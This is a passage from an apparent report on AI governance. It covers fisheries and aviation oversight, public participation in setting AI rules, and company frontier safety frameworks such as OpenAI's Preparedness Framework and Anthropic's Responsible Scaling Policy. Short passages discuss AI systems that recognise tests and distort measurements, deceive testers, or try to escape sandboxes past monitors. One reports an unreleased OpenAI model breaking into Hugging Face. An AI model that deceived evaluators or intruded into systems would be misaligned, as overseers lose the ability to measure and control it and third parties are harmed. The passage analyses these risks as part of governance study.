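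Existing rules also create interests that depend on them. Steady cold water below the dam on the Kootenai supports a popular trout fishery, and the spring floods that sturgeon need might damage it. Walters warns that a compromise flood could be large enough to harm the trout but too small to help the sturgeon. AI rules will create similar interests, because businesses that have built products on something a model can do have a reason to oppose restrictions on it, whatever new evidence emerges about its dangers.

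### Conditions for governing a shared resource

Some communities have nevertheless managed a shared pasture, forest or fishery successfully for centuries. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Dietz, Ostrom and Stern describe governing such resources as a "coevolutionary race", because technology and society change and people find ways around the rules. They list five conditions that make success more likely, and say that few places meet all of them. They weren't writing about AI, but one can apply their conditions to it:

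| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply | Partly. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but dangerous abilities are hard to measure |
| Change is moderate | No |
| Users communicate often and have close social ties | Partly. A few companies lead the field, but they are rivals and work in different countries |
| Users can exclude outsiders cheaply | For a time. Training a leading model is expensive, but costs fall and released models spread |
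| Users support monitoring and enforcement | Conditionally. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so |

Rapid change does the most damage here because it also weakens the other conditions. As costs fall, for example, more developers enter, and they are harder to monitor and have fewer ties to one another. Cooperation from most developers may also not be enough, because one reckless AI developer might cause a disaster for everybody, whereas a fishing boat that breaks the rules takes only some of the fish.

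Rules work better when the people subject to them find them credible. In Maine, lobster fishers have had a strong influence on the rules and mostly obey them. Rules for cod and similar fish were set from the top down, using models that fishers didn't believe, and compliance was relatively low. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules saved the fishery from destruction but doubt they caused the later boom in catches.

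Monitoring can fail even after a clear warning, as it did with Canada's northern cod. After the stock nearly collapsed, Canada took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast in 1977. During the 1980s government scientists believed that the cod were recovering, so officials set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. But the scientists had treated several distinct populations as one and relied on data from offshore catches. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller cod and doubted the official estimates, but the government ignored them. The stock collapsed, and Canada had to close the fishery. For AI, this is a reason to take complaints from users and staff seriously even when benchmark scores look good.

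### What made aviation different

Aviation has come much closer to making the cycle routine, and McCray and colleagues include aircraft safety certification among their five examples of planned adaptation. An accident in December 1974 led the United States to collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same place during the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

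A national system for reporting aviation safety problems began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These protections do not cover crimes, but they reduce the fear of admitting error that held back the agencies Walters worked with.

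Accidents are investigated by a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, since 1975. The board can't make rules, but it publishes recommendations. Because it has no rules of its own to defend, it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airline or the manufacturer. Flight recorders give its investigators evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. When the FAA accepts a recommendation, it can order every US operator of the affected aircraft to make the change.

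Aviation is also well suited to learning from mistakes. Pilots and others send in tens of thousands of reports a year, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt. Even after a terrible crash, investigators, regulators and the rest of the industry can still respond. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight applies to many later ones. The hundredfold fall in death rates that Barak cites took 50 years, and better engines, navigation and training contributed to it alongside investigation.

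Good investigators do not guarantee a quick response. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software responding to a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded it only after another one crashed in Ethiopia five months later, bringing the death toll to 346. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and independent investigation after the first crash did not make up for that lack of independence in certification.

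### What AI proposals borrow

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, take their approach from environmental governance, citing Dietz and colleagues. They want governments, companies, academics, civil society and citizens to help monitor AI and revise the rules quickly. Government committees of permanent officials and invited experts would recommend new requirements, which could be brought into force through a shortened legal procedure. Organisations would have to register AI incidents, and a fixed share of AI investment, perhaps 3%, would go to governance and safety. Governments could start by piloting a few measures this way.

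These proposals address some of the known obstacles. Dedicated funding could pay for monitoring, and an incident register could collect warnings that would otherwise stay inside one company, as United's did. Reuel and Undheim borrow less of the experimental method, recommending pilots and trials of rules in controlled settings but not asking regulators to state rival predictions or set up comparison groups. Without these, a government could revise its rules every few months and learn as little as the managers on the Columbia did.

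Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that quick revision could leave loopholes, allow too little time for analysis and make it hard for businesses to plan. Companies might also gain too much influence over the process, and Reuel and Undheim speculate that AI systems themselves might too. They suggest outside reviews, scheduled periods for deeper analysis and published timetables for changes. These would help, but the extra reviews and analysis would use up some of the time the shortened procedure saves.

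Other writers object to fixed rules because people adapt to them. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) criticises laws that sort AI systems into risk categories. A company might split a high-risk system into smaller parts to avoid the category, and harm could move to places that regulators watch less closely. Compliance would then rise without making anyone safer. The argument is plausible, but Paz doesn't measure how often this happens.

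Paz recommends simulating a rule's effects before introducing it, to discover unintended consequences rather than to forecast what will happen. Walters would probably agree with that use, since he calls models toys that help people think clearly. But his cases suggest that regulators would be tempted to keep improving the simulation when they should be testing the rule.

Under Xavier's framework, public bodies would classify each use of AI partly by whether its errors are reversible, much as Walters would. They would also choose arrangements that work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The framework's fixed review dates are harder to rely on, because there were many such promises that McCray and colleagues could not confirm were kept. The air quality reviews had a legal deadline, and opponents could sue when the agency missed it. A ministry that adopts Xavier's framework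 voluntarily would have no legal deadline, and opponents could not sue it for missing a review.

### How far the record applies to AI

The institutional obstacles are likely to carry over to AI governance, because they come from people and organisations rather than ecosystems. AI companies have reasons to sound confident about their products, and officials who restrict a popular system will hear complaints long before they can show that they prevented any harm. Far more money is also at stake than in most of Walters's cases.

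In some ways AI is easier to study than an ecosystem. A popular system produces evidence from millions of uses in days, and its developer can assign safeguards to users at random. The developer can also rerun past situations, as OpenAI did when it replayed earlier incidents to see whether its new safeguards would catch them. Managers of the Columbia River can't repeat a past spring with more water to see what would have changed.

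Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Mallards change little from one year to the next, so waterfowl managers can keep adding to what they know, but a safeguard that works on one AI model may fail on the next. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it would double 15 times during a five-year review cycle like the one for air quality. Faster experiments will help only if their results still apply to later models.

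Small trials may mislead too. Walters and a colleague once proposed reducing the catch of sockeye salmon throughout British Columbia's Fraser River to see whether the stocks would recover. Government biologists preferred a cheaper trial at one or a few spawning sites. Walters objected that salmon might return to abandoned sites only when the whole river was crowded, and a small trial couldn't reveal that. Tests on a single AI agent could similarly miss what happens when thousands of agents interact.

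All these fields have experience with people who respond strategically to oversight. Fishers evade limits, for example, and pilots may hide mistakes. But the salmon and aircraft being inspected don't change to mislead the inspectors, whereas an AI system that recognises a test can distort the measurement on which every later step depends. Aviation persuaded pilots to report their mistakes by protecting them from punishment, but nobody knows whether any similar offer would make a deceptive AI system reveal its aims.

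Investigators would have to rely on evidence that the AI system can't alter, as they rely on flight recorders after a plane crash. Logs of an agent's actions could serve this purpose if they are complete and secure. Someone independent would also need access to the logs, and at present AI companies largely decide who gets it.

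## Experiments in public and stakeholder participation

Most of the people who bear the risks of AI work for neither an AI company nor a regulator. Participation means giving some of them a part in deciding how AI systems behave or which rules apply to those systems. It is supposed to supply knowledge that insiders lack, as inshore fishers could have done for the officials managing Canada's cod if the officials had listened. It is also supposed to make decisions legitimate, so that people who dislike a rule still accept it because they accept how it was made. The most ambitious aim is to have the people who would suffer the harm agree to bear the residual risk, because otherwise the developer accepts it on their behalf.

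How much participation can achieve depends partly on how much power the organiser gives up. In a consultation, the organiser collects opinions and then decides alone. In a deliberation, participants study the subject and discuss it before giving their opinions, but the organiser may still decide alone. Participants share power only if they can make or block a decision. The best-known experiments in participation on AI have been consultations and deliberations.

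### Turning votes into training rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains the model to prefer responses that fit them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the main alternative, in which hired raters pick the responses they like better.

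The 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. But only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public, who can be harmed by AI even if they don't follow it.

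Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that this kind of training can't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, so participants couldn't ask AI companies for such features through this process.

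A simple majority vote would have let a large group override a small one. Instead, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement that 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with scores only 0.38, even if group A is twice the size of group B and about 77% of all voters therefore agree. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would just miss it. Huang and colleagues chose this cutoff because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, not because anyone had judged it to be the right amount of agreement.

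*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the experiment promising but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, because either group can block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group. There were also few votes per statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, which is at most about 140 for each surviving statement. If a third of those came from the smaller group, 80% agreement in that group would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance could easily have decided which statements reached the cutoff.

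The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on making AI easy to use, and it included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was relatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

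Human raters noticed little difference between the models. In one safety comparison, they were 22 points apart on a chess-style rating, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

They also had no direct way to test whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. The principle about disability or something else in the public constitution may have reduced the bias.

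The experiment had a small effect on Claude. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reports that the company added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. The addition still shows how participation can supply knowledge, because Anthropic's own list had left the subject out. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* describes as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it.

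### What OpenAI adopted and declined

The Americans who voted in Anthropic's experiment mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign of common ground, but acknowledged that people can support the same principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, almost everyone wants a chatbot to be honest, but they may disagree about what it should tell a frightened patient.

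OpenAI asked about particular cases instead. It began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In February 2025 it reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had led to some changes in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, though it said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller survey that August of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about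 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's partly for that reason.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and put them through an internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text defines this as content for a broad audience, about any topic or politician, that doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

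LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other popular ideas. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards.

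OpenAI's refusal over political content is defensible. Participants considered one prompt at a time, and a letter written to persuade one voter looks harmless, but ten million letters, each playing on a different voter's fears, could distort an election. Somebody has to consider that combined effect. However, OpenAI made this judgment alone and didn't take its final proposals back to the participants. It also says that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which are the rules that matter most.

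A follow-up to the same study shows how much disagreement a single set of rules can hide. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good response to each prompt, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 of them. Many of these conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. *CoVal* also includes a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which Hitzig and colleagues say often reflects the dominant views.

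The researchers then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank fresh responses. The crowd's criteria correctly predicted which of two responses an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. A company can therefore learn what a crowd wants on average and still often be wrong about what an individual user wants.

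### Informed opinion about agents

Neither survey gave people much chance to change their minds. James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford tries to give them that chance through deliberative polls. A representative sample receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers then record what people think. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on one that the lab ran with Meta. Tech Policy Press's *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that 1,500 people from six countries took part in two such forums on chatbots and agents, and that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

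In November 2025 the lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, with support from Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess them from a person's location or language.

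These preferences are sensible, but it is hard to find anything the companies did differently because of them. Meta's account mentions no product changes. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. A consultation that confirms existing plans is weak evidence that participants have influence.

Meeting the demand for approval protects people only if somebody reads each request before agreeing to it. Someone who authorises fifty actions a day may soon stop reading the requests.

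The forums have at least kept up with the technology. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* notes that Meta's second forum had already asked how agents should offer people proactive, personalised help. Stanford has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. But the countries and questions have varied, which makes it hard to tell whether opinions changed as AI became more capable. Forum organisers could repeat a few questions each time, such as whether an agent may spend money without asking, just as the managers of American waterfowl count the same birds every year.

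They would also need a comparison group, since the news, rather than the discussion, may change people's opinions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions. The Colorado sample was too small to support strong conclusions about the state, with a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

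Any participation process also has to finish in time to influence decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* warns that companies are already deploying agents, so decisions about them are "de facto being made" while people debate what the rules should be.

### Drafting the European code

The European Union has tried participation on a larger scale, mostly with organisations rather than ordinary citizens. Its AI Act needed a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it from September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. These included AI developers, businesses that build on their models, industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, according to the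 Commission. They joined four working groups and could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July. The Commission called the third draft's structure more streamlined, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, but industry bodies still objected to its rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments. In that draft the experts also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess to a list of further risks for them to consider. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the drafters of weakening protection of fundamental rights.

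Many of the complaints were about access. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting through interviews and lobbying papers, and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

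In June 2025 the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published the same month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

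These accusations come from campaigners and an opinion article, and access doesn't prove influence. Industry also complained. Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, written from the industry's side, called the work rushed and wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the code was fair, because a group that got nearly everything it wanted could still complain about the rest.

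There was good reason to listen closely to the companies, because they know which tests are practical and a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing at the end of July 2025, while Meta refused. But because the code needed their signatures, developers could threaten to withhold them. No other participants had that leverage, and the code would have gone ahead even if a disability charity, for example, had walked out.

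The format also favoured large companies. Chatham House reports that some groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a draft for two weeks, while a small charity may have one person with other work to do. Longer deadlines would help the charity but add to the response lag, and drafting already took about ten months. Paying small groups for their time and giving them technical staff would reduce the imbalance without adding to the delay.

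### Participation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They distinguish three kinds of participation, arguing that participation as work must be recognised as work, participation as consultation must suit its context, and participation as justice must be genuine and long-term. They think these requirements conflict with the industry's desire to extract what it needs and apply one product everywhere.

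Some of this criticism fits the later experiments well. People who rank chatbot responses for OpenAI do much the same job as the raters AI companies hire, and the company gets useful data whether or not it changes a rule. Both Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey also reduced a wide range of opinions to one set of defaults. OpenAI says it might in future offer several sets, each reflecting a different outlook.

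*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, makes a related objection to Anthropic's new constitution, which gives Anthropic the final say, above the businesses and individuals who use Claude. The article argues that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should remain open to democratic debate. For example, it argues that whether militaries should use AI to choose bombing targets is a matter for legislatures and treaties, however conscientious a company's chief executive may be.

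Consultation can still achieve something when participants have no formal power. Anthropic added the disability principle to Claude's constitution although no participant could insist on it. OpenAI also published its survey data and named two proposals it had declined, which gives critics a fuller and more specific record to dispute than they would have if it had consulted nobody.

But influence of this kind lasts only as long as the company wants it to. This is a serious weakness for safety because competition can make a developer less willing to correct its course, and participants who can only advise are easiest to ignore when the pressure to release a product is greatest. A company could bind itself by promising in advance to adopt any proposal that wins enough support or publish its reasons for refusing. It could go further and let an outside panel delay a release. The panel would not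 lose money by doing so, though it might be slow or come to depend on the company for information and funds.

### Consent, secrecy and technical judgement

Hardly any of the conditions under which a patient consents to an operation apply to frontier AI. The patient has heard about the risks, can refuse, and is mainly risking her own health. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients there may never have used it, and they had no chance to refuse. Asking everyone individually is impossible, so consent would have to be collective, through elected governments or bodies they authorize.

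A representative survey doesn't amount to public consent to the risks of AI. A sample of 1,000 Americans may show fairly accurately what Americans would accept, but nobody authorised those people to accept it for other Americans, let alone for people in Kenya or India. The experiments also asked about chatbot behaviour and the proper use of agents, not what chance of a disaster people would tolerate. And any consent would need renewing as systems change, because someone who accepted the risks of a chatbot in 2023 hasn't accepted those of an agent that can work unsupervised overnight.

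People also need information to give informed consent, and companies keep much of it confidential. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's assessment. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a weakness in a safeguard helps people exploit it. A small panel of citizens could see the evidence in private, as jurors sometimes do in court. Everyone else would then have to trust the panel, but its members would at least have no stake in the product.

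Ordinary people can help judge the dangers of AI, despite the remaining objection that they don't understand the technology well enough. They often know more than experts about how a product fails them, and they don't need to understand a neural network to say whether a bank's agent should be allowed to move their savings without asking them. They are entitled to decide such questions of value, even though their values differ and change.

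Public opinion does not determine whether a safeguard works. If 90% of people believe that a monitor will catch an agent trying to escape its sandbox, the monitor is no more likely to catch it, and an agent that can deceive its testers can probably deceive a citizens' panel too. The public could reasonably insist that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stay below one in a million, but somebody would have to show that a given model met that standard, and no developer can currently measure a risk that small.

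## Company safety frameworks and how they were revised

Since developers can't yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, they measure what the model can do and choose safeguards to match. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for doing this with its most capable models. Most of these policies are based on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place or to hold back its work until they are.

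People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that thinks AI-designed weapons are decades away gives up little by promising to guard against them once a model reaches a set threshold. Deciding early should also shorten the response lag, as with the automatic triggers Xavier proposes for public bodies. But the promise is useful only if the company can tell when a model has reached the threshold and keeps its word even when that becomes expensive.

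### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a policy with two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches the *High* threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the *Critical* threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage before release.

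Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical capability in cybersecurity as a model's ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

In early August 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and found large advances in programming and hacking. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it acted before it was certain. According to Help Net Security, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the model's encryption, and stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also turned on a monitor that checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word)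 and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitor increases computing use by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. Under the framework, a group of internal safety leaders then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

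The threshold led OpenAI to accept a large computing bill because of a suspicion. But even at "Critical", OpenAI could release the model if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and no number defines what is sufficient. OpenAI ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate, all within four weeks. It had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities first, but it kept the final decision.

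A threshold also fails to protect against a model whose abilities the company has underestimated. In July, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was running the new monitoring on that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company hadn't realised what the model could do.

### What twelve policies have in common

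By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, so it is not neutral, but the comparison consists mainly of counts and quotations that anyone can check.

All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests, and conditions for halting a release each appear in nine policies. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include a plan to bring out a model's full ability in tests. Without one, a tester who gives a model a single attempt may miss what a criminal would get from it in a hundred attempts.

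Every company kept the right to change its policy, and a third gave no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The commitments also vary in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, while xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold at the time was an ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same help, a new model may enable nothing unique, so Meta's threshold can shift as competitors release models, while OpenAI's baseline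 stays fixed. None of these terms is defined by a number, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results meet the threshold.

### How the frameworks scored

METR checked whether an element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to grade how firm and detailed the commitments were. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and the criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

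| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting commitments that others have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

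Hardly any framework has a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a company is accepting more risk than before.

The ranking is less reliable than the individual findings. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and if identifying risks counted double, OpenAI would lead by 33.0% to 32.6%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

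They also graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that published little would score badly, while one that made strong promises and broke them would score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on test results that its framework had promised. The draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4, omitted the thresholds.

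That sequence looks bad, but it covers only two points in time. Readers can follow Anthropic's framework from the start because the company has published eight versions of it, with notes on most of the changes.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The dates below come from Anthropic's (2026) record.

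| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Links safeguards to capability levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; separates two levels of AI research ability |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the security standard for insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
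| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives Anthropic's trust a role in outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, and ASL-3 covered the next step up. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

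Anthropic described the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it.

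Version 2.0 made the escape clause much easier to use. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, though it would also press the US government to act. An ordinary competitor in a hurry could meet this condition, whereas the earlier clause required an actor that was close to malicious.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed its tests of how well models work on their own without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it try several times and choosing the best answer. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy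 called for, because nobody knew how to predict that margin reliably.

Few companies publish such a list, and Anthropic was probably right that these lapses did little harm, but its response to them is more debatable. It addressed one lapse by starting to track the missing techniques systematically. But it responded to a three-day delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Because AI was improving so quickly, the longer interval gave dangers more time to develop before the better tests were run. Anthropic also changed the policy to acknowledge that it couldn't meet the safety margin requirement.

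The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's plan, published the previous October, had four layers. The company would vary access according to who the user was, and programs called classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough programs would examine conversations afterwards. A team would repair the defences whenever someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to break its rules.

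Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, credits the policy with making this happen. Good defences against jailbreaks needed help from many teams that had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common deadline. He thinks Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without something very like it. He works for Anthropic, so his view isn't independent, but he describes specifically how the commitment changed what people did.

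In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. ASL-3 security had never covered "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to sophisticated insiders in general and to any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Such insiders are hard to stop, but the change let the company meet the standard with less protection than it had previously required.

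### What version 3.0 changed

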